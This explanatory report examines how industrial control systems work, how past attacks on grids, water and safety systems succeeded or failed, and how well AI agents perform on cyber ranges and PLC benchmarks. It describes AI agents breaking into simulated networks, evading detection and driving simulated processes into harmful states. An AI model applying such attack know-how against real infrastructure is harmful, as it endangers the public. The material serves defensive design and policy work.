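# Should critical infrastructure be designed to resist hijacking by a far faster and more capable system?

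## How is critical infrastructure controlled, and why is it connected to the internet?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that provides electricity, water, fuel, transport and other services a society cannot go without for long. Computers run most of it, starting pumps, opening valves and switching circuit breakers. Engineers call these computers and their networks and devices operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) of an office. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards agency NIST lists sixteen critical sectors, from dams to food and agriculture, and notes that OT is present in all of them.

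Engineers designed much of the technology that controls critical infrastructure for closed networks that only a plant's own staff could use. Operators have since connected those networks to offices, suppliers and the internet. These connections raise the question of whether the builders of power grids, water works and pipelines should assume an attacker who acts far faster than control room staff and finds flaws they cannot. The answer depends partly on how a command reaches a pump or a breaker, and on what can block it.

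### From the control room to the breaker and back

Utilities use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to run equipment spread over a wide area. For example, to disconnect a line at a distant substation, an operator in an electricity company's control centre selects the breaker on a screen and orders it open. The system's control server then sends the order to the substation as a short message by cable, radio, telephone line or satellite.

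At the substation, the message arrives at a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a similar device called a remote terminal unit. A PLC is a small industrial computer that runs in a continuous cycle. In each cycle, or scan, it reads the sensors and stored values, runs the control program and sends new commands to the equipment (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, *PLCBench*, 2026). The operator's message changes a stored value, which may be a named symbol on one make of PLC and a numbered register on another. On the next scan, the program reads the new value and the PLC switches an output, which opens the breaker.

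The confirmation travels back along the same route. A sensor registers the breaker's new position and the PLC stores it. The control server collects these readings at fixed intervals (NIST gives five and sixty seconds as examples), although field equipment can send an urgent alarm without waiting for the next collection. The symbol on the operator's screen changes only after the server receives the new reading. The operator never sees the breaker, so anyone who can alter the messages can also alter what the operator believes about the plant. NIST lists false readings, sent either to hide a change or to provoke staff into making a harmful one, among the incidents an OT system may face.

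Many orders are less direct. A water operator may enter a set point, such as the desired level of a tank, and leave the PLC to start and stop the pump. Such control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing reliably. Staff at modern plants therefore already supervise equipment that works faster than they do.

Engineers usually sort these components into layers using the Purdue model. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the model's levels roughly as follows.

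| Level | What it contains | In the substation example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process, with its sensors and actuators | The breaker and the sensor that reports its position |
| 1 | PLCs and remote terminal units | The controller in the substation |
| 2 | Supervisory control and operator screens | The SCADA system in the control centre |
| 3 | Site-wide operations: data archives, scheduling, engineering workstations | The computer from which an engineer reprograms the controller |
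| Above 3 | The office network | Email, billing and accounts |

Attackers often aim for level 3, Rodda and Mavroudis note, because it bridges the business systems and the real-time controls.

### Devices that act without the operator

Some equipment acts without commands from a control centre. A protective relay measures the electricity on a line and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the measurements go outside safe limits. It runs its own program, so it works even when the link to the control centre is down. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants also have safety systems, which are controllers separate from the ones used for normal operation. A safety system usually has its own sensors and shut-off equipment, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold.

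How well these devices protect against an attacker depends on what they connect to. Builders historically kept safety systems physically separate from ordinary control systems. NIST reports that some modern designs let the two communicate, and that some vendors combine both functions in one device. Relays also often exchange data with the control network. Umbelino (2026) warns in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a survey by the security company Bitsight, that an attacker with access to an exposed substation network can also reach the relays and cut the power by tripping high-voltage breakers.

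### Commands without proof of the sender

The devices exchange messages in industrial protocols, many of which date from a time when a controller's only link was a cable inside the plant. Anyone who could send a message was already inside the plant, so designers saw little reason to verify the sender. Engineers later adapted the same protocols to ordinary computer networks. Modbus, the most widely used, has no built-in security, so any device on the network can read a controller's values or write new ones. IEC 104, which grid operators use to manage substations and breakers, also has no built-in authentication. An attacker who reaches such a controller can operate it by sending correctly formed commands, without finding a flaw in its software.

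The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in February 2026 that secure versions of these protocols have been available for more than two decades, MeriTalk reported, yet many operators still use the old ones. CISA interviewed operators and found that a major obstacle was fear that the switch would make their systems less available, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Operators have reason to worry, because a plant often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and older controllers may lack the memory or computing power for encryption. An operator can leave the old devices in place and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between network segments, but traffic that doesn't pass through the gateway remains unprotected.

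Operators also replace this equipment slowly. NIST puts the working life of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and Umbelino gives 20 to 30 years for some hardware. A controller that a utility installs in 2026 could still be running in the 2050s. That is a reason for design standards written now to consider the attackers of later decades, however serious the threat is today.

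### Why operators connected their plants

Companies connected their control systems to other networks largely because of cost and convenience. Cheap standard computers, Ethernet and internet protocols replaced specialised equipment. Once a plant's controllers used the same technology as its offices, the two were easy to connect, and doing so gave managers a live view of production.

Distance was another reason. Pump houses, well sites and substations often have no staff on site, and a link lets a small crew monitor many of them from one room and diagnose faults without a long drive. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) notes that a cellular modem may be the best or only connection available at such places. Vendors need access too, since sometimes only one company can service a given system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, tells operators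 to map every outside link to their most important systems. These links are likely to include routine and emergency vendor access, contractors, cloud services, corporate systems, neighbouring utilities, and the dispatchers who schedule power stations.

Electricity generation has to match demand from moment to moment, so a power station's control system must exchange data with the grid's to keep output in line. Where a market sets the schedule, the station's orders change through the day. Wind, solar and batteries add more machines to coordinate, too many for a control room to direct by telephone. *Surfing the Wave*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (Stockton, 2025), reports that more than five million solar systems now operate in the United States. Companies known as aggregators combine the output of many small sources and control it through software. Sources that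 feed the grid through power electronics, chiefly solar, wind and batteries, make up 85 percent of the new generation under development for the US high-voltage grid.

Stockton also finds that aggregators typically have little or no cyber security expertise and that most US states set no mandatory rules for them. He still considers it impractical to reverse the trend and argues for securing the new equipment instead.

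A production report only has to leave the plant, so it can go through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. An outward-facing diode does not work for a vendor repairing a PLC or an aggregator discharging a battery, because they have to send commands inward. These inward links are harder to give up, and they are also the ones an attacker would most want. In joint principles issued in January, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its British counterpart ask operators to write a business case for each connection, including whether it would make the system harder to isolate in an incident.

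### Exposed, reachable and isolated

People often describe a plant as "connected to the internet" without saying how, and the differences matter a good deal.

A controller is directly exposed when anyone on the internet can send it a message. CISA (2026) reported in July that attackers were locking operators out of exposed programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at US water utilities. It warned that some connections ran through cellular modems that a vendor or contractor may have installed without documenting them.

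Other controllers have no public address but can be reached through a system that does. Rodda and Mavroudis describe an intruder who enters the office network through an internet-facing machine, finds a workstation with access to both office and plant, and commands the PLCs from there. A vendor's remote-access service can open a similar path. The FBI recommends a secure gateway that brokers and monitors every remote connection. This is much safer than direct exposure, but anyone who takes over the gateway or an authorised user's account can still reach the controller.

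Isolating a vital system means disconnecting it from all other networks while continuing to run it. A system is vital if it belongs to the minimum set needed to deliver an essential service. Some plants keep their systems permanently isolated, which is often called an air gap. Others use on-demand isolation, which means they stay connected in normal times but keep a tested ability to disconnect when a threat appears.

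Physical separation means that a vital system shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with any other network. The Australian Signals Directorate treats it as a precondition for physical isolation. A plant with its own switches and servers may still have a live link to the office, but it can cut that link. If its controllers depend on a server shared with the office, cutting the link may stop the plant.

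Operators can be wrong about whether their systems are isolated. An undocumented modem can expose a pump station that its operator believes is isolated, and few operators have the means to notice. Umbelino cites an estimate by the security firm Dragos that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring.

### How many devices are exposed

Several companies scan the public internet and record the devices that answer in an industrial protocol. Censys observed an average of about 134,000 such hosts in early 2026, including over 40,000 in the United States. The total was roughly 4 percent higher than in 2024. Umbelino searched for fifteen protocols and counted around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025. Rodda and Mavroudis searched for a different set of fifteen and found 68,243 devices. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026), based on work with Siemens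 and the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the 2024 figure at nearly 20 million.

That last figure is almost 300 times the lowest, probably largely because it covers a broad category, "operational technology-related devices". A figure somewhat above 100,000 seems reasonable for equipment that responds directly in an industrial protocol.

Even this narrower number is a poor measure of danger to essential services. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and scanners filter out only those they recognise. Many others run the heating and lighting of buildings. Modbus and Niagara FOX, a system for managing commercial buildings, together account for about half of Umbelino's total. Scans also miss devices that use unusual settings. Owners are hard to trace because about 70 percent of the hosts that Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration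 data often points to the telecommunications company and doesn't show whether the device is a town's water pump or a greenhouse fan.

The largest group of systems missing from the counts is those that can be reached through an office or a vendor. A utility with no exposed devices can still be vulnerable to an intruder who starts with an employee's computer. The counts therefore don't measure how many vital systems a skilled attacker could reach, but they do show that many controllers are still on the public internet, even though keeping them off it is a basic precaution.

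### What the design standard would have to cover

Rodda and Mavroudis compare the usual defence to a walled garden. Operators guard the perimeter and leave the devices inside largely unchanged, since changing them may cost too much. They write that this approach is pragmatic but makes the perimeter a single point of failure, with defenceless equipment behind it.

Hijacking a control system means gaining enough command over it to make its equipment do what the attacker wants, and an intruder who gets past the perimeter may still fail to do this. If the intruder changes a value in a PLC, the control program may overwrite it on the next scan. A relay or safety system may also shut the process down before any damage occurs.

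The disputed standard would have designers assume a far more capable attacker, human-directed or autonomous, that exceeds the defenders in speed, skill and number of simultaneous operations. They would have to ask how it could get in, and then assume that it is inside, can send every command the operator can, and ask what it could make the equipment do. A power station would fail this test, however good its firewall, if one message from inside could wreck a generator. A water works with a mediocre firewall might pass if the worst command anyone could send would stop a pump for an afternoon.

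## What have past hijackings achieved, and what limited the damage?

A few commands from inside can wreck a generator. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, demonstrated this on a 27-ton diesel generator in the Aurora test of March 2007. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. The engineers used a protective relay to open the generator's breaker and close it again when the generator was out of step with the grid. Each time, the grid wrenched the shaft back into line, and within about three minutes the machine was smoking and beyond repair. The engineers paused between attempts to inspect the damage, so an attacker would have needed less time.

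The laboratory team didn't have to break in, had studied the generator, and could send it any command. Attackers outside the laboratory have seldom had all these advantages at once, and most have done far less damage.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack to destroy equipment in service is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. According to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, the US and Israel developed it, and it made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site destroy themselves. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

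The enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection. The worm probably entered on USB sticks that contractors or staff brought in, and then spread until it reached the computers used to program the PLCs. From there it altered the speed of the centrifuges at intervals while playing recordings of normal readings to the control room, so the staff saw machines break down for no visible reason.

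The attack went on for months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010. But enrichment continued, and the attack was exposed when the worm spread to computers elsewhere and a security company in Belarus identified it.

Isolation failed to keep Stuxnet out, but it made the attack much harder. The worm's makers couldn't control it from outside, so they had to build in all the information about the plant that it would need. That took detailed inside knowledge and probably years of state-funded work.

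### Ukraine's blackouts

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power in parts of western and central Ukraine. They had entered the office networks of three regional electricity distributors through infected email attachments, then used stolen staff logins to reach the control systems. Remote access required no second proof of identity. The intruders took over the operators' screens and opened breakers at around 30 substations while some operators watched the cursor move. About 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to nathanhammer, a blogger who has collected official reports on such incidents.

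The intruders also tried to slow the repair by wiping computers and corrupting the devices that carried commands to the substations. The control rooms could not close the breakers remotely, so staff drove out and closed them by hand. Without those crews, the outage could have been far longer, because parts of the control system took months to restore.

A year later, malware now known as Industroyer sent commands directly to the breakers of a transmission substation near Kyiv, using the grid's own protocols. The attack cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity demand for roughly an hour, until staff again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only the first stage of the plan. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, but failed because it addressed them incorrectly. If it had succeeded, staff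 would have switched the lines back on with no protection against a surge. If Slowik is right, the attackers expected staff to restore power by hand and meant to use that to cause lasting damage.

### An attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now called Triton. They got to an engineer's workstation through a badly configured firewall, then loaded their own code into the safety controllers. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked the change, but someone had left it in the position that permits reprogramming. In 2026, the FBI and EPA were still asking operators to keep such switches in the "run" position (*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*).

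The controllers detected a mismatch between their processors and shut the plant down, as a safety system should when its output may be wrong. This happened in June and again in August. Staff took the June shutdown for a technical fault and restarted the plant. After the August shutdown, the plant stayed closed for about a week.

Nobody was hurt, and investigators never established what the attackers planned to do next. The attackers may have wanted to stop the safety system from acting during a later attack on the plant's process, which could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. The US government blamed a Russian state research institute. An error in the attackers' code probably triggered the shutdowns, so good design and luck both helped protect the plant.

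### Water utilities

In November 2023 the words "You have been hacked" appeared on the controller of a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still used its factory password. Staff took it offline and ran the station by hand. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, 34 of them at water systems, and attributed the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Two months after Aliquippa, hackers with links to Russia guessed the password of a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. The town then disconnected the system and switched to manual operation.

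The attacks of July 2026, which locked operators out of exposed PLCs, were much more widespread. CISA observed activity against more than 100 water systems that month and said none of it had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. But utilities told the FBI and EPA of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. One organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

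When the pump at the treatment plant stopped in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the town drew on a storage tank while staff looked for the cause. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, intruders carried out a coordinated attack on Poland's energy sites. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, they entered at least 30 wind and solar farms through devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Every one of these devices was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many controllers behind them still had factory passwords. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some devices and deleted files from others,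 including protective relays in two cases.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska found that the intruders had enough access that they might have interrupted generation too, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

On the same day, the intruders launched a wiper, a program that destroys files, at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had obtained administrator accounts. Security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A senior minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's findings on the farms don't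 support that claim, although the minister may have had the heat plant in mind.

The attackers got further at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a hacked wind farm, through a private cellular network run by the grid operator, to a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The two sites were otherwise unrelated, but the network let any device on it contact any other. The attackers studied the heat plant for more than a week, then stopped the PLCs that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set passwords to keep the staff out.

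Staff began the recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still active in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) found that attackers entered the heat plant through a private cellular network, by a route the team had never seen in a real attack. CERT Polska now advises operators to treat these networks as untrusted. Operators commonly regard them as a form of isolation, and in July 2026, nine days before the report, the FBI and EPA listed them among the ways to protect modems at remote sites.

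### The British plant and the Caracas blackout

Much less is public about the power plant that went offline in Britain in July 2026. The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August and blamed hackers linked to Iran. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* relays the newspaper's account that staff needed four days to restore the plant, which the authorities have declined to name. A government source called its output "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. The Jerusalem Post reported that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident and wrote that nobody lost power.

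According to SecurityWeek, other newspapers based their stories largely on the Telegraph's, and official bodies have released almost nothing. The attribution to Iran therefore rests mainly on one newspaper's sources. How the intruders got in and what commands they sent have not been made public. They may have ordered the generator to stop, or staff may have stopped it after losing control. The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* calls the entry "relatively unsophisticated" but gives no source.

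The evidence is thinner still for Caracas, which lost power on 3 January 2026 while US forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro. The blackout and its timing are well established, and Zonouz (2026), in *Hacking the Grid*, attributes it to manipulation of the grid's control systems and rules out bombs and severed lines. He studies such attacks and explains how one could work, but he cites no malware, logs or witnesses from Caracas. US forces were also striking targets around the city that night, so physical damage could explain at least part of the outage. A cyberattack is plausible, but the case adds little to what is known about how hijackings succeed or fail.

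### How attackers got from access to damage

Most of the attackers got in easily, with Stuxnet the main exception. nathanhammer concludes from official documents that every confirmed incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with something like a shared or factory password or an open remote login. The same was true of the Polish farms, and in Ukraine in 2015 a second login check would have hindered the attackers.

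Attackers who can get in with a default password have no reason to reveal a better method. CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group, is known for defacing operators' screens in 2023. By 2026 it had tools for rewriting control programs and faking the values that operators see, yet it still got in through controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of research, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). In August 2026, US agencies warned of AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

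Getting in did not guarantee a physical effect. Zhou and colleagues gave AI agents network access to real PLCs connected to simulated processes. In 75 of 240 trials, the agent caused and sustained the intended harm. In another 62, it changed something the process depended on but fell short. Among all trials with such a change, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 percent when agents could observe more of the process. The agents evidently lacked some knowledge of the plant, which fits the long periods of study before the attacks in Ukraine and Poland.

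Operators lost time when their readings were false or missing, or when they misjudged the cause of a failure. Stuxnet's false readings hid the attack for months. In 2020, ransomware encrypted the computers that operators at a US gas company used to monitor its pipeline. The company shut the pipeline for about two days, although the attackers never tampered with the controllers. Managers at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed the failure on a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska opened an investigation only because it knew of the other attacks that day.

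Operating equipment by hand shortened the disruption in Ukraine and in several American towns. This works when someone who knows what to do can reach the equipment and the equipment is intact, since closing an open breaker can't restore power from a wrecked generator.

### Is the infrastructure robust, or were the attackers weak?

In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized" and had caused minimal damage, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Most of the cases above were similarly limited. Whether this means the infrastructure is robust depends on what kept each attack small. The answers in the last column below are inferred from the published accounts.

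| Case | What kept the damage small | Could a better attacker have overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Staff closed the breakers by hand | Only by damaging equipment as well as switching it off |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Staff restored power by hand, and the attack on the relays failed | Probably, by addressing the relays correctly |
| Triton, 2017 | The safety controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant | Probably, with code that didn't cause the fault |
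| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | The farms ran without a link, and the grid could spare them | It might have stopped the farms, but the grid would have stayed stable |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Staff responded quickly and had backups | Unclear without knowing what the turbine's protection would have allowed |
| British plant, 2026 | The plant was tiny | Not by attacking that plant alone |

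Some of these limits are real strengths, because a grid with spare capacity can lose 30 small farms no matter who attacks them. The Washington Free Beacon column argues that the United States also benefits from having thousands of separate utilities, because an attacker would need detailed knowledge of many different systems to cause a general collapse. It also cites a warning by Jon Wellinghoff, a former head of the US federal energy regulator, that losing nine well-chosen substations could black out the whole country for more than a year and a half. Both claims can be true, because a network can tolerate random losses and still fail when someone picks the right targets. But a hijacker would have to destroy equipment at those substations to cause an outage that long, because if the hijacker only opened breakers, crews could close them within hours.

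In the two most dangerous cases, Triton and Ukraine in 2016, the attackers' mistakes seem to have limited the damage at least as much as the defences did. The attackers in Poland also made mistakes. When their automated attack failed on one device at a farm, it did not go on to the next. At the smaller heat plant, they failed to connect to some motor drives, probably because they hadn't studied them well enough. CERT Polska found that a language model probably wrote part of the wiper they used against a manufacturing company that day, and it ran slower than the simpler method it was apparently meant to improve on. A far more capable attacker would make fewer such errors and test its tools first.

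Less capable attackers also improve. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's cyber directorate, told the Wall Street Journal that he always assumes his enemy will be better in the next war, NDTV reports. Iran-linked hackers are now suspected of reaching targets well beyond water systems, including energy tankers and supermarket refrigerators in France.

The known cases are also an incomplete sample. Staff at the Saudi plant and the Polish heat plant both mistook an attack for an ordinary fault, and staff elsewhere may have made the same mistake without anyone correcting it. The British plant was far below the size at which a generator must legally report an incident. Small attacks probably go unrecorded more often than large ones, so these gaps don't suggest that disasters have gone unnoticed, but attackers may have had more practice than the public cases indicate.

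Attackers' restraint is harder to measure than their skill. In February 2024, CISA and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told Congress in November 2026 that Iran, Russia and North Korea also seek access to US infrastructure, which they could use in a future conflict, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. States have good reasons to wait, such as the risk of provoking retaliation or revealing access they may need later. While they wait, the absence of a large attack does not show that the equipment could withstand one.

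## How fast and capable an attacker should designers assume?

Most past attackers worked at human speed, and several made mistakes that spared their targets. The designers of equipment that may run into the 2050s have to decide how much better an attacker to plan for. They can choose from roughly three levels:

- AI-assisted hackers are people who use AI to work faster and to make up for skills they lack.
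- Expert-level agents are AI systems that carry out a whole attack without human help, about as well as a skilled professional, and can run in hundreds of copies at once.
- A superhuman system would outperform any human team and might exploit flaws that no human expert would find.

AI-assisted hackers are already probing industrial equipment. Expert-level agents have broken into well-protected simulated networks and disrupted simulated industrial processes, but the evidence for a superhuman system is indirect.

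### AI-assisted hackers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 controllers, a family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used in factories, energy facilities and waterworks. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that the hackers searched internet scanning services for exposed controllers. Their tools could read and change a controller's memory and control program, and the hackers disguised the tools as ordinary monitoring software.

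The agencies described this as reconnaissance and capability development, and reported no physical damage. They judged that the hackers were studying their targets so they could disrupt them later. The targeted models include some that Siemens makes for safety systems.

The hackers used published information, known flaws and devices with default passwords. The agencies believe AI sharply reduced the expertise and time needed to turn these into a working tool. That could let groups attack controllers when previously they could do little more than deface an operator's screen.

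A working tool is still not enough to hijack a plant. In January, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to identify monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In the study, by the security vendor Frenos, three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36 percent. Frenos tested the plans only in simulation, and some left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

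*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. In NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency's head warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has already called one attack on a government department "AI-enabled". The attack left some services offline for at least a week, but "AI-enabled" could mean anything from AI-written emails to an AI that ran the whole intrusion.

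Operators can stop much of what the August advisory describes by keeping controllers off the internet and replacing factory passwords. A design standard aimed only at AI-assisted hackers would therefore resemble existing advice, with stricter enforcement.

### Expert-level agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step takeover of a company's office network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

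The seven models AISI had tested by February 2026 did much better on the office range than on the industrial range. The best run on the office range completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office range, in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish the industrial range, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, a newer version of the model finished the office range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

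Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network because AISI gave the models a foothold inside, no defenders were watching, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates a research company's network, which resembles the office systems an intruder may have to cross before reaching a plant. The builders left no deliberate way in, and the NCSC helped review the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

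*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The conditions still favoured the attacker, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the models' use for hacking. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and one of Windows' stronger defences was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended.

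Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the range may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Other tests suggest that agents are better at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* evaluated the other model that solved Zero Energy. The model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, where its predecessor had scored 51 percent. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight simulated company networks, some of which had decoy machines and other defences. The best system, which used the older GPT-5.5, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside the networks. Agents often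 triggered the decoys or left warning signs.

This weakness will help only operators who monitor their networks. If Dragos is right that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks have any monitoring, most plants would miss even a clumsy agent once it got past the office network.

### From the controller to the machinery

An agent that reaches a controller still has to make the equipment do something harmful. Zhou and colleagues tested this step in PLCBench, published in August 2026. They connected four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. They ran five AI models three times each on every combination of controller and process, for 240 runs in total.

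The agent knew the controller's network address, what the process did and what harm to cause, and it could watch the process respond. It didn't know how to communicate with the controller or which stored values mattered. It had up to an hour and 100 actions to push the process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. The 240 runs ended as follows.

| Where the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
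| Before the agent could read any data from the controller | 98 |
| After reading data, but before changing a value that affected the process | 5 |
| After changing such a value, but without sustaining the harm | 62 |
| Sustained harm | 75 |

Whether agents got past the first obstacle depended mostly on the controller's make. They read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58, but from the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi in only 12 each. An unfamiliar interface evidently slowed the agents down, but this is weak protection because a better model can learn the interface. GPT-5.5 caused sustained harm at least once on every combination of controller and process.

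The second obstacle was the process itself. Many agents disturbed a process but couldn't keep it in the harmful state, because the control program or its built-in protection reversed the change. In the hardest task, the agent had to fill one tank above 85 percent while keeping a connected tank between 45 and 60 percent. In another, it had to hold a temperature above 130°C, although automatic cooling started above 135°C.

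GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and caused sustained harm in 38 of those. The other four models succeeded in 5 to 15 of their 48 runs. GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so the best agents available in December 2026 would probably do better.

The experiment does not show that an agent could wreck a power station. Keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds may do no damage, and a real plant may have relays, relief valves and staff that the simulation left out. But the researchers also limited the agents by capping their rate of commands and barring them from reprogramming the controller, which the attackers in Saudi Arabia did in 2017.

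### How many copies, and who could run them?

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber security comes close to describing an expert-level agent. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, a model gets this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

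OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its own results consistent with it. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened", or GPT-6.2 Astra may be more capable.

Running many copies costs little. At the median price of a Zero Energy run, attacking 200 such networks would cost about $34,000. Weaker models cost even less. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a full-length test on an AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models from before Mythos, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded in only 5 of its 48 PLCBench runs, so the cheapest model is not the best value for an attacker.

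The companies that own the strongest models can refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse. That control ends once an open-weight model catches up, because users can run it on their own machines. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months. Even if he is wrong by several years, equipment that a utility installs now will probably be exposed to attacks using such models for most of its working life.

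### A superhuman system

AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

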